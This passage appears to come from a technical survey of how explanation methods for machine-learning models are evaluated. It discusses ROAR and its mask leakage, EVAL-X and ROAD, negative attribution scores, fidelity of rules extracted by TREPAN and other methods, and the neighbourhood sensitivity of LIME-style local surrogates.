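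They also prove that such methods tend to leave out features like x3, whose only role is to determine which other features matter. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal value makes cardiac imaging the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal value may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can pick the right scan for each patient without ever selecting troponin. In the table, keeping only the copied feature likewise omits x3 and still gives 100%, although flipping x3 changes the output at half of the instances.

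The leak also affects the scores of sensible explanations. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A sensible explanation highlights the object. Removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the same side, so a retrained network can still give the right answer, and the explanation gets a bad score.

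Their analysis uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. With C for the class, M for the mask (the pattern of gaps) and x′ for the altered image, they split what the new network can learn into three parts:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The term on the left determines the accuracy a network can reach. The evaluator wants to measure I(C; x′ | M), the information in the surviving pixel values. I(C; M) is the information in the mask alone, and the subtracted term offsets I(C; M) only to the extent that the mask is hard to recognise in the altered image. For the label-announcing ranking on the switch function, the mask contributes one bit and the pixel values contribute nothing. The subtracted term is zero because the value 1/2 marks every removed feature.

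Rong and colleagues then measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by training a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. When the removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, another small network could tell them from the original pixels with almost no errors. A ROAR accuracy of 80% could therefore come entirely from the shapes of the masks.

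### A judge that cannot learn the code

Jethani and colleagues' remedy, EVAL-X, trains the evaluation network to predict the label from inputs with randomly chosen features removed, so the positions of the missing features carry no information about the class. The trained network then predicts the label from the features that an explanation selects.

On the switch function, a judge trained this way and given only x1 or only x2 does best by predicting that the output equals that value. Its accuracy is then 75% for the label-announcing ranking and 100% for the truthful one. Given x1 alone, it assigns its prediction a probability of 75%, and adding x3 = 1 would raise this to 100%. A score based on probabilities would therefore give x3 some credit, which accuracy does not.

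EVAL-X still scores explanations with a new model. Jethani and colleagues allow this model to be trained on either the true labels or the outputs of a trained model. EVAL-X would test faithfulness to the black box only if the new model were trained on the black box's outputs, and even then the new model's errors could lower an explanation's score.

### ROAD: making the gaps hard to see

Rong and colleagues tried to hide the gaps instead. Their method, ROAD (Remove and Debias), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing values at once. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the replaced pixels by their smoothness.

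To see whether this helped, they compared removing the most important pixels first with removing the least important first. If an explanation is good, accuracy should fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. With the average colour as the replacement, the two orders gave unrelated rankings of eight explanation methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad came last among the Integrated Gradients variants in one order and first in the other, the same reversal as in the switch function. With the new replacement values, the correlation rose to 0.61.

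Retraining also became almost unnecessary. Rankings of explanation methods with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. When removed pixels were filled with the average colour, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09. ROAD therefore skips retraining and queries the original network, which cut the time to evaluate one explanation method from 3,903 seconds to 33. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) uses ROAD rather than ROAR because retraining takes so much computation. The greater benefit may be that the evaluator is again testing the model being explained, as in other deletion tests without retraining.

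Agreement between two orders of removal is evidence of consistency, but both tests could still be wrong. Rong and colleagues admit that no replacement can make the mask entirely invisible if both the mask and the image depend on the class. The averaging also relies on neighbouring pixels being alike. Values in a table of patient records have no such neighbours, so an evaluator would have to predict each missing value from the other columns.

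Hiding which features were removed leaves another bias in place. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished explanations and tested them again. The blur is applied without using the model, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

The likely reason is that removing a solid block of pixels destroys more of a photograph than removing the same number of scattered pixels, because a network can reconstruct a scattered pixel from its surroundings. On a dataset of 200 bird species, Song and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels without using any model to choose them. The retrained network reached 62.0% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered and 5.3% when they formed one rectangle. Across unblurred explanation methods, the smoothness of the mask alone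 accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since some of the large gap in the ImageNet results may come from the shape of the removed regions. Sara Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods tend to remove whole objects while the others remove scattered pixels, and another NeurIPS reviewer had asked whether ROAR favours coarse explanations. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the masks next to the scores, but do not advise against using ROAR. Their experiments cover only images, so the size of the bias in text or tables is unknown.

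Researchers still draw stronger conclusions from the test than it supports. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that ROAR accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls most steeply for its own method, to about 30% with half the pixels removed, and concludes that the method most accurately identifies the features behind the model's decisions. But a smoother mask would also produce a steep fall.

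### Features with negative scores

ROAR removes the highest scores first, so features with strongly negative scores are the last to go, however much the model relies on them.

The same exact SHAP scores for the switch function can get the worst or the best possible result in this test, depending on whether the evaluator ranks features by signed score or by absolute value. At (0, 1, 1), the output is 0 and the scores are −3/8 for x1, 1/8 for x2 and −1/4 for x3. The copied feature, x1, has the lowest score because it pushes the output down, while x2 has the highest even though flipping it has no effect. If the evaluator removes the highest-scoring feature from all eight instances, the retrained model reaches 100% accuracy, the worst possible result. If the evaluator instead removes the feature with the largest absolute score, this always removes the copied feature, and accuracy is 50%, the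 best possible result.

Explaining the predicted class solves the problem when there are two classes, because it reverses the signs whenever the prediction is 0, but it may not when there are more. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about features that two classes share. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 pictures in ten equal classes, with large wheels in all 100 pictures of trucks and in 50 of the 100 pictures of cars. ROAR removes the wheels from the truck pictures, because they are the best evidence for "truck". It leaves them in the car pictures, where they have a negative score because they count as evidence for "truck" and against "car".

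Before removal, one in three pictures with large wheels showed a car. Afterwards, only pictures of cars have large wheels, and the mutual information between the wheels and the class "car" more than triples, from 0.057 to 0.186 bits. The theorem states that removal increases the information in this way. Its proof assumes that removal deletes the shared feature from every picture of one class and from none of the other, that the feature is more common than the class, and that a first-order approximation holds. Real explanations don't fit these assumptions as neatly, but the mechanism doesn't depend on a bad explanation. It is also another form of the leak, since the presence of a feature now depends on the label.

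A feature that supports the predicted class can even get a negative score. Classifiers usually convert the raw scores for each class into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose three classes have equal raw scores, and a feature then adds 0.5 to "car", 1.5 to "truck" and nothing to the third class. The probability of "car" falls from 33% to 23% because "truck" gained more. An explanation of that probability therefore gives the feature a negative score, so ROAR leaves that part of the car in the picture.

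Sara Hooker and colleagues' results show signs of the problem. On Birdsnap, a network trained on the full photographs reached 66.65% accuracy, and one trained on a random 10% of the pixels reached about 38%. With Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, training on the highest-scoring 10% gave 65.36%, and training on the lowest-scoring 10% gave 64.54%. If low scores marked unimportant pixels, the lowest-scoring 10% should have given poor accuracy. Their high accuracy makes sense if the lowest scores are large negative ones, though the outlines of the masks could also explain both results. Squaring the scores, which discards their signs, moved all three basic methods from below the random control to slightly above it.

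### Keeping pixels and fine-tuning

The simplest remedy is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues also do this, but they prefer keeping the top-ranked features to removing them. An explanation does well under removal only if it identifies everything in the image that any network could use, whereas under keeping it only has to identify enough for a good prediction, which is closer to what the explained model needed.

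They tested both on three small datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL10 (photographs). In each case, only 10% of the pixels remained.

| Dataset and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, top 90% removed | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, top 10% kept | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, top 90% removed | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
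| CIFAR-10, top 10% kept | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| STL10, top 90% removed | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
| STL10, top 10% kept | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 72.0% |

Every method does worse than random when features are removed, as in the original study. When features are kept instead, every method beats random, and Integrated Gradients comes first on all three datasets.

To reduce the computation, they replaced retraining with fine-tuning, which starts from the weights of the explained network. In the fastest version, they froze the hidden layers and adjusted only the final layer, which converts the network's internal features into classes. With 10% of the training images and 10% of the training rounds, this was 100 times faster than retraining. It also kept most of the explained model intact, which partly addresses the objection that ROAR examines a different network. Integrated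 Gradients still ranked first, with 36.3% on STL10 against 15.3% for random pixels.

These results seem to contradict Sara Hooker and colleagues' finding that keeping features distinguishes poorly between methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed signed and unsigned scores. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad discard the signs, while the basic methods retain them, so removal seemed to distinguish well between methods mainly because it separated these two groups. The ImageNet results support this explanation, because neither test separates the three basic methods much. Their accuracies span 3.6 points under removal and 3.4 points under keeping.

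The reply does not explain why VarGrad, which has no negative scores, did so badly when the evaluator kept its top pixels. One possible reason is that these pixels lie close together. A compact patch reveals less about the photograph than the same number of scattered pixels, so clustering would hurt a method when its top pixels are kept, for the same reason that it helps when they are removed.

The reply also does not rule out a leak. On MNIST, Integrated Gradients does worst under removal and best under keeping, as does the ranking that encodes the label on the switch function. L2X reached 96% on the same digits with a single pixel. Cai and colleagues report no network trained on the masks alone, so their tables do not separate informative pixels from informative mask outlines. Freezing the hidden layers probably makes a code harder to learn, because those layers were trained on complete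 images, but the final layer can still learn to associate a mask shape with a class.

### Judging a test by the ranking it produces

To decide which test was right, Cai and colleagues argued from theory that Integrated Gradients should beat SmoothGrad because it compares the image with an explicit baseline, and that SmoothGrad should beat the plain gradient because it reduces noise. ROAR's results contradicted this order, while the keeping test's results mostly matched it, which Cai and colleagues took as evidence for the keeping test.

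The argument is somewhat persuasive when a test ranks nearly every method below random. For finer distinctions it is circular, because people run such tests to find out whether methods with attractive theories work. Integrated Gradients, for example, guarantees that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline, but not that the ten per cent of pixels with the highest scores are enough to recognise the object. The comparison may also favour Integrated Gradients over the plain gradient, which has no baseline, because the evaluator replaces the removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses. Cai and colleagues consider this match necessary for a fair test, since the scores have meaning only relative to that baseline.

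Their larger experiments did not produce the expected ranking. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, keeping half of the pixels according to Integrated Gradients and adjusting only the final layer gave 50.1% accuracy, against 38.1% for random pixels. On SwinT, an image network built on the transformer architecture, the corresponding figures were 52.0% and 45.4%, while a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients reached 68.5%. Removing the half of the pixels with the largest absolute Integrated Gradients scores reduced accuracy slightly less than removing random pixels.

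Cai and colleagues call this a collapse of Integrated Gradients and suggest two causes. The path from the baseline to the image may run mostly through regions where the output hardly changes, so the gradients there carry little information. Or opposing effects may cancel. For the function (x1 − x2)² at the point (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0), the gradient is zero all along the path, so both features score zero, even though changing either one alone to 0 would change the output from 0 to 1.

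Both explanations are plausible, and the method may well have failed. But they blamed the test when ROAR contradicted the theory on small networks, and the method when their own test contradicted the theory on SwinT. If they had blamed the test both times, they would have had to reject their own test too. The blame problem therefore extends to the test, which may also be at fault when a result contradicts the theory.

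A fairer check uses explanations whose quality is known independently of any favoured method. On the switch function, a sound test should score the truthful ranking above both the random ranking and the one that encodes the label. Removal with retraining and EVAL-X both pass, but keeping with retraining fails because it gives the truthful and label-encoding rankings the same score. For a large network, no truthful ranking is known, but an evaluator can still include bad explanations, such as random blocks, blurred copies of the explanations, and masks whose outlines encode the class. If any of these scores as well as the method under study, the method's score is not evidence of faithfulness.

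## Fidelity as a test of rules extracted from a model

ROAR and LOCO test an explanation by training a new model. Fidelity, the other established test of global explanations, instead compares the explanation's outputs with those of the original model. The explanation must therefore be able to make predictions itself, as a decision tree or a list of if-then rules can.

Researchers obtain such explanations by rule extraction. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) describes the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. Although training a decision tree directly on the data would be simpler, networks predict better than such trees on some problems. A tree that imitates the network may keep some of this advantage, and it also gives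 people an idea of what the network learned.

### Using the network as an oracle

Many early methods searched through possible rules and tested each one against the network. A rule can require a yes/no feature to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so n features allow 3ⁿ combinations of conditions. The switch function has three features and therefore 27 combinations, but thirty features would allow about 200 trillion.

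Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated rule extraction as a learning problem rather than a search problem. A trained network can label any input, so a learning algorithm can request as many labelled examples as it needs. Their algorithms extracted conjunctive rules, which require all of their conditions to hold, and m-of-n rules, which require at least m of n conditions to hold. In their experiments, this was more efficient than searching. However, as Craven later explained, the method had to check whether every input in a region belonged to one class, which is hard to do for a network with several layers.

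A year later, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which only asks the network to classify one input at a time. It therefore works with almost any classifier. TREPAN builds a decision tree in five steps:

1. Replace the label of every training example with the network's answer.
2. Find the node where a further split could improve agreement the most. The score of a node n is reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the estimated agreement with the network there. A node that receives 10% of inputs and agrees on half of them scores 0.05, so it comes before a node that receives 40% and agrees on 90%, which scores 0.04.
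3. Generate extra inputs for that node and have the network label them. TREPAN draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to the node.
4. Choose a split, which may be an m-of-n test, after considering at least 1,000 examples.
5. Repeat until the remaining nodes almost certainly contain one class each, or the tree has 15 internal nodes.

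An ordinary tree algorithm has few training examples left by the time it chooses the lowest splits. TREPAN can generate more.

Craven and Shavlik tested it on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same class. The table compares their results with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned a tree directly from the data.

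| Problem | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four problems, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Craven's later experiments used a revised algorithm and trees with up to 31 internal nodes, and fidelity ranged from 89.1% to 96.8% across six problems.

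### Equal accuracy does not mean agreement

Akhavan Rahnama instead defines fidelity as the difference in accuracy between the global explanation and the black box. This can give a very different result from counting how often their predictions agree.

Suppose there are 100 test cases and two classes. The black box is wrong on cases 1 to 20, and the surrogate is wrong on cases 21 to 40. Both are 80% accurate, so the difference in accuracy is zero, but they disagree on the first 40 cases and agree on only 60%. If both had been wrong on the same 20 cases, the difference would still be zero, but they would agree on all 100. In general, if the black box has error rate e and the surrogate has error rate s,

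1 − (e + s) ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |e − s|

A large difference in accuracy therefore proves that the two models disagree, but a small one does not prove that they agree.

TREPAN's trees were less accurate than their networks by similar margins: 2.7 points on heart disease, 2.7 on protein coding and 3.0 on promoters. But they disagreed with the networks on 5.9%, 7.6% and 14.3% of test cases, respectively. Since there are only two classes, exactly one of the two models is right whenever they disagree. On promoters, the network alone must have been right on about 8.7% of cases and the tree alone on about 5.7%. Those 5.7% count towards the tree's accuracy even though they are errors in its description of the network.

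A network that predicts the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark is an even clearer example. Craven found that, over 216 test days, the network correctly predicted the direction of the next change 61.6% of the time and the extracted tree 60.6%, a difference of two days. Yet fidelity was only about 80%, so the network and the tree disagreed on roughly forty days.

Accuracy can also mislead an evaluator when the black box is bad. For example, the failed switch model outputs x1 every time and is right on 75% of instances. The surrogate "output = x2" is also right on 75%, so the difference in accuracy is zero, but the two agree on only half of the instances, which is chance level. The surrogate "output = x1" reproduces every output of the failed model, including the wrong ones, and has 100% fidelity. Fidelity does not depend on the true labels, so it does not penalise an explanation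 for the model's mistakes, and in this respect it avoids the blame problem.

The difference in accuracy is still useful for judging a model meant to replace the black box, although agreement is the right measure for judging an explanation. Following earlier authors, *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) distinguishes extracting rules to understand a black box from extracting them to build a readable replacement. Someone who plans to replace the black box needs to know how much accuracy they would lose, and it hardly matters whether the new model makes the same mistakes. Akhavan Rahnama refers to studies that aimed to replace black-box models, so the definition may come from this second use.

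A weakness of counting agreements is that every disagreement counts the same. In the exchange-rate example, trading on the tree's predictions produced gains and losses close to those from trading on the network's, despite their disagreements. Craven's explanation is that many of the network's predictions were near zero, where a tiny change turns "up" into "down", and that the tree reproduced the larger predicted movements better. He found the same pattern in a network that controls lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with four internal nodes matched the network's choice to stop or continue about 90% of the time, and most of the disagreements came when the network gave the two actions almost equal values. A fidelity of 80% therefore does not show whether the disagreements are all trivial or include serious ones.

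Fidelity can also look high when one class is rare. If a model assigns 5% of people to a class, a rule that never assigns anyone to it has 95% fidelity. Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints*, recommend an F-score for such cases. It combines recall (the share of the model's positive cases that the rules also classify as positive) with precision (the share of the rules' positive cases that the model also classifies as positive). A rule that never assigns anyone to the rare class has zero recall, so its F-score is zero.

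### One surrogate and one population

A global surrogate is meant to stand in for the black box on every case in a population. An evaluator can take a random sample of that population, keep it out of the extraction process, and run both models on it. The share of cases on which they agree estimates how often the surrogate will match the black box on new cases. Because there is only one surrogate, all the test cases contribute to the same estimate. With 1,000 cases and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about two percentage points.

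Fidelity has to be measured on cases that were not used to build the surrogate. Ramon and colleagues illustrate this with a table that lists the identifiers of the people whom the model places in a class. The table agrees with the model on all of those people, but it never places a new person in the class, because a new person's identifier is not in the table. Craven adds that the test cases should come from the real distribution of the data, so that each kind of case counts in proportion to how often it occurs.

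On the switch function, the rule "output = x1" agrees with the model on all four instances where x3 = 1. Where x3 = 0, it agrees on the two instances where x1 and x2 are equal. Its fidelity is therefore 6/8, or 75%. A two-level tree that splits first on x3 and then on x1 or x2 agrees on all eight instances, so its fidelity is 100%.

These figures assume that all eight instances are equally common. If x3 were 1 in 90% of cases, the rule "output = x1" would have 95% fidelity, though neither the rule nor the model had changed. In the remaining 10% of cases, the rule would still match the model only half the time. A high average can therefore hide a group for whom the explanation is useless, and a person in that group could not tell this from the score.

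Akhavan Rahnama objects to fidelity for local surrogates because the surrogate and the black-box model learn from different data and labels. This objection also applies to TREPAN. The networks learned from real examples with their true labels, while the trees learned from both real and artificial examples, all labeled by the networks. Craven and Shavlik still compared the trees with the networks on a common test set.

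A surrogate learns from inputs drawn from a fitting distribution, and an evaluator measures its fidelity on inputs drawn from an evaluation distribution. Craven changed the first while keeping the second fixed. When TREPAN drew its artificial inputs evenly from the whole range of possible values, rather than imitating the training data, fidelity on real test cases fell considerably on three of six problems. The drop was largest in diagnosing faults on telephone lines, where the algorithm placed its splits in regions with hardly any real cases. A mismatch between the two distributions can produce a worse surrogate, but the test still measures how much worse it is.

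### Fidelity and complexity

A black box used as its own explanation would have perfect fidelity but explain nothing. A fidelity score is therefore informative only together with the surrogate's size. For the switch function, the best possible fidelity depends on the number of questions in the tree as follows.

| Questions in the tree | Best possible fidelity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 75% |
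| 3 | 100% |

The second question brings no improvement, so someone who stopped as soon as fidelity levelled off would miss the correct tree. Many tree algorithms would not find it either, because they choose each question by its immediate benefit. Knowing x3 alone does not help predict the output, so these algorithms start with x1 or x2 and then need five questions to reach 100% fidelity.

Real models require larger compromises between fidelity and simplicity. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, give a toy example with two features in which a tree with seven leaves and a depth of five agrees with the black box on 92% of points. They motivate local surrogates by noting that a simpler surrogate can reach the same fidelity if it only has to cover a small region. In Craven's experiments, the trade-off was clearest for a network that predicts which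 syllables of English words are stressed, where fidelity kept rising as the tree grew. Ramon and colleagues limited the size of their trees in advance, using at most three levels of questions to explain models that predict personality from the spending of 6,408 people.

How to measure size is less clear. TREPAN's trees have few nodes, but a single m-of-n test can contain many conditions. In the 1996 experiments on promoters, TREPAN's trees averaged 11.7 internal nodes and 105.5 feature references, while C4.5's trees averaged 7.0 of each. Craven concludes that TREPAN's trees are generally as comprehensible as ordinary ones, but that is hard to accept for the promoter trees, and he did not test it on people.

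### Right outputs, wrong reasons

A surrogate can match every output and still be wrong about how the black box works. If x4 is a copy of x1 in the switch data, an extracted tree that uses x4 has 100% fidelity to a black box that uses x1. But a user who relied on the tree would wrongly conclude that changing x1 alone never affects the output.

Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish external fidelity, which is agreement between outputs, from internal fidelity, which is agreement between decision processes. They measured both for methods that condense a random forest into a short list of rules. Their own method uses integer programming, an optimisation technique, to select rules from the forest so that every training case satisfies exactly one selected rule. They compared it with three older methods, RuleFit, SIRUS and NodeHarvest, on 14 classification datasets. Each forest had 500 trees, each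 with two levels of questions, and each method could extract at most four rules.

One measure of internal fidelity was the number of trees in the forest that shared at least one condition, such as "age ≤ 40", with the extracted rules. Another was an F1-score that compared the features in the rules with the top 5% of features in the forest's importance ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Disagreement with the forest | Trees sharing a condition | Match with top features |
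|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | 10.7% | 35.5% | 0.546 |
| RuleFit | 9.7% | 17.8% | 0.259 |
| SIRUS | 5.4% | 6.4% | 0.571 |
| NodeHarvest | 17.9% | 11.2% | 0.152 |

SIRUS imitated the forest's outputs best but shared conditions with the fewest trees. Integer programming disagreed with the forest twice as often as SIRUS, though both averaged 80% accuracy. One reason may be that integer programming selects rules by their errors on the true labels, not by their disagreement with the forest. According to Bonasera and Carrizosa, earlier studies of rule extraction from tree ensembles also compared methods by predictive performance and neglected fidelity. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) likewise evaluates its global rule sets by the number of rules and by how well they predict the classes.

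The advantage of integer programming in shared conditions is less impressive than it looks, because the method explicitly favours rules whose conditions recur throughout the forest, and so optimises something close to what is being measured. The measure may also be too strict about thresholds. On one dataset, SIRUS split a feature at 57.97 and RuleFit split it at 57.95. These conditions separate almost the same cases but would not count as a match.

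The two internal measures also rank SIRUS differently, placing it last on shared conditions and first on important features. Shared conditions at least refer to the forest's actual structure, but a neural network has no such conditions. For other models, an evaluator would have to compare the features that matter in the surrogate with those that matter in the black box, and the second list would itself have to come from an explanation method. With permutation importance, for example, correlated features could distort that list, so a surrogate that used the right features could score low on internal fidelity.

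## What fidelity measures when the surrogate is local

Akhavan Rahnama rejects fidelity as a test of local surrogates because they are trained on different data and labels from the black box, but so are global surrogates such as TREPAN's trees. Poyiadzi and colleagues count any simple model trained on the black box's outputs as a global surrogate, even if its inputs are not the original training data. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) cites Craven and Shavlik's success with extra inputs as a reason for generating inputs around a single instance.

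A surrogate should take its labels from the black box, because it has to reproduce the model's mistakes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that imitated a neural network closely but predicted real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. That is a reason not to use these surrogates for prediction, but it does not mean they misdescribe the network.

Different training data and labels therefore cannot be the decisive reason. It matters more that a local surrogate, unlike a global one, has no obvious population from which to draw test cases, because it only has to match the black box near one instance. Someone must decide how near, in which directions, and whether the inputs there have to be realistic.

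Each instance also has its own surrogate, so average fidelity does not show whether a particular surrogate is good. It is unclear which surrogate should cover a new instance. In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) tested local surrogates on new data by matching each new instance to the closest training instance and using that instance's surrogate. They acknowledge that this approach has obvious limitations.

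An evaluator can easily get enough test inputs by generating them and querying the black box. But Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, know of no LIME implementation that sets aside some perturbed inputs for testing, so a surrogate can overfit the few inputs it was fitted to. Testing on new inputs solves this problem, but the evaluator still has to choose a neighbourhood to draw them from.

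### Recoding inputs as ones and zeros

The most important difference in training is that LIME usually recodes its altered copies as rows of ones and zeros, which limits how closely a surrogate can match the black box. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses LIME's default settings for tables of continuous features. With these settings, LIME divides each column into four bins with equal shares of the data. For each altered copy, it picks a bin at random in every column and draws a value from that bin. The surrogate receives a 1 if the value is in the same bin as the instance's value, and a 0 otherwise. Two instances in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the black box gives them different outputs.

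Garreau and von Luxburg prove that when the black box is linear and LIME uses enough copies, its weight for a feature is the feature's true coefficient multiplied by the difference between the mean of the instance's bin and the average of the other bins' means. For a feature spread evenly from −10 to 10, four bins have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. If the instance is in the third bin, the difference is 2.5 − (−0.83) = 3.33, so LIME reports 3.33 times the coefficient. With five bins and an instance in the middle one, the difference is zero, so LIME gives the feature zero weight however large its coefficient. In an experiment with ten features, changing from four bins to five moved all ten weights close to zero.

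The four-bin case also shows that a good explanation can have low fidelity. If every feature of the instance is in its third bin, LIME's weights are exactly proportional to the true coefficients, but the surrogate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the black box's output, because its one-or-zero inputs don't show where in the column a value lies. For the same black box, the figure is 56% if every feature is in its top bin. Both figures assume that all copies count equally and that values are evenly spread within each bin.

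Han and colleagues say that fitting a model with binary inputs to one with continuous inputs is not true function approximation. Users can fix this defect by switching off LIME's binning, but every local surrogate still needs a neighbourhood.

### One instance, many neighbourhoods

The switch function has binary features anyway, so recoding plays no part in it. At the instance (1, 0, 1), consider the linear surrogate

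g = x1 + x3 − 1

The surrogate gives the correct output at the instance and after each of the three single flips. Its weights are 1 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1 for x3, so the nonzero weights are correctly on the two features whose flips change the output. But it agrees with the model on only six of the eight possible inputs, or 75%, when outputs of at least 0.5 count as 1. It is wrong whenever x3 = 0 and x2 = 1. At (0, 1, 0), it outputs −1, while the model outputs 1.

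A least-squares fit over all eight inputs gives 0.5 · x1 + 0.5 · x2. This surrogate leaves out the switch and gives x2 a weight of 0.5, although flipping x2 at (1, 0, 1) does not change the black box's output.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) uses a family of neighbourhoods that range between these extremes. An input's probability is proportional to exp(−σ · number of flips), where the user chooses σ. This is the same as flipping each feature independently with probability q = 1/(1 + e^σ). For the switch function at (1, 0, 1), the best linear weights are 1 − q for x1, q for x2 and 1 − 2q for x3. The table shows three cases. R² is the share of the variation in the black box's output that the surrogate accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than a constant.

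| Chance of flipping each feature | Weight of x1 | Weight of x2 | Weight of x3 | R² in that neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

Once q exceeds 1/3, x2 outranks x3. Each set of weights is the best possible for its own neighbourhood, so we cannot use fidelity to decide which ranking is right until we have chosen the neighbourhood by some other criterion.

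Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a no free lunch theorem. However well a simple surrogate fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least the distance between the black box and the closest simple model. On the switch function, every linear surrogate is off by at least 0.5 at some input. They also show that eight popular methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all fit a linear model around the instance and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. Comparing two of these methods in the neighbourhood that one of them uses therefore favours that method.

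Surrogates for real models are also sensitive to the size of the neighborhood they are fitted to. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted surrogates to a neural network in circles of different sizes around one point, and the coefficient of one feature changed from positive to negative as the circle shrank. Garreau and von Luxburg saw coefficients change sign with LIME's kernel width. In *s-LIME* (2022), Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest for wine data at three kernel widths. Changing the width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features, and a width of 0.1 gave every feature a weight of zero.

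The zeros come from how LIME samples. It generates copies of the instance without regard to the width, then uses the width to weight them. When the width is very small, nearly all the weight falls on the instance itself, so the surrogate has no variation to fit. Gaudel and colleagues instead draw the copies at roughly the chosen distance. As that distance shrinks, the surrogate's coefficients approach the black box's gradient. For a random forest, the coefficients still go to zero because the forest's output is constant within small regions.

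A smaller neighbourhood also makes an explanation less useful. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that people may learn very little from a surrogate that is simple and accurate only in a tiny region, so they treat the region's size, which they call coverage, as a third property beside fidelity and complexity.

### What a shift in the data proves

Akhavan Rahnama had measured how LIME's copies differed from real data before describing the blame problem. In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Rahnama and Boström (2019) used a support vector machine classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity". For each of 717 test documents, they generated n LIME copies and found the n most similar training documents. They then tested whether the two samples could have come from the same distribution, and called a rejection at the 5% level a data shift. They repeated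 the test on the classifier's outputs for the two samples and called a rejection there a label shift.

| Copies per document (n) | Documents with a data shift | Documents with a label shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 417 (58%) | 239 (33%) |
| 5 | 681 (95%) | 209 (29%) |
| 10 | 710 (99%) | 336 (47%) |
| 20 | 717 (100%) | 515 (72%) |
| 100 | 717 (100%) | 716 (over 99%) |

They ran a similar experiment on ImageNet photographs with Inception V3, an image-recognition network. Searching the whole training set for similar images took too much computation, so they compared the copies of each photograph with random photographs from the class the network had predicted. All 188 photographs showed both shifts at every sample size from 50 to 500.

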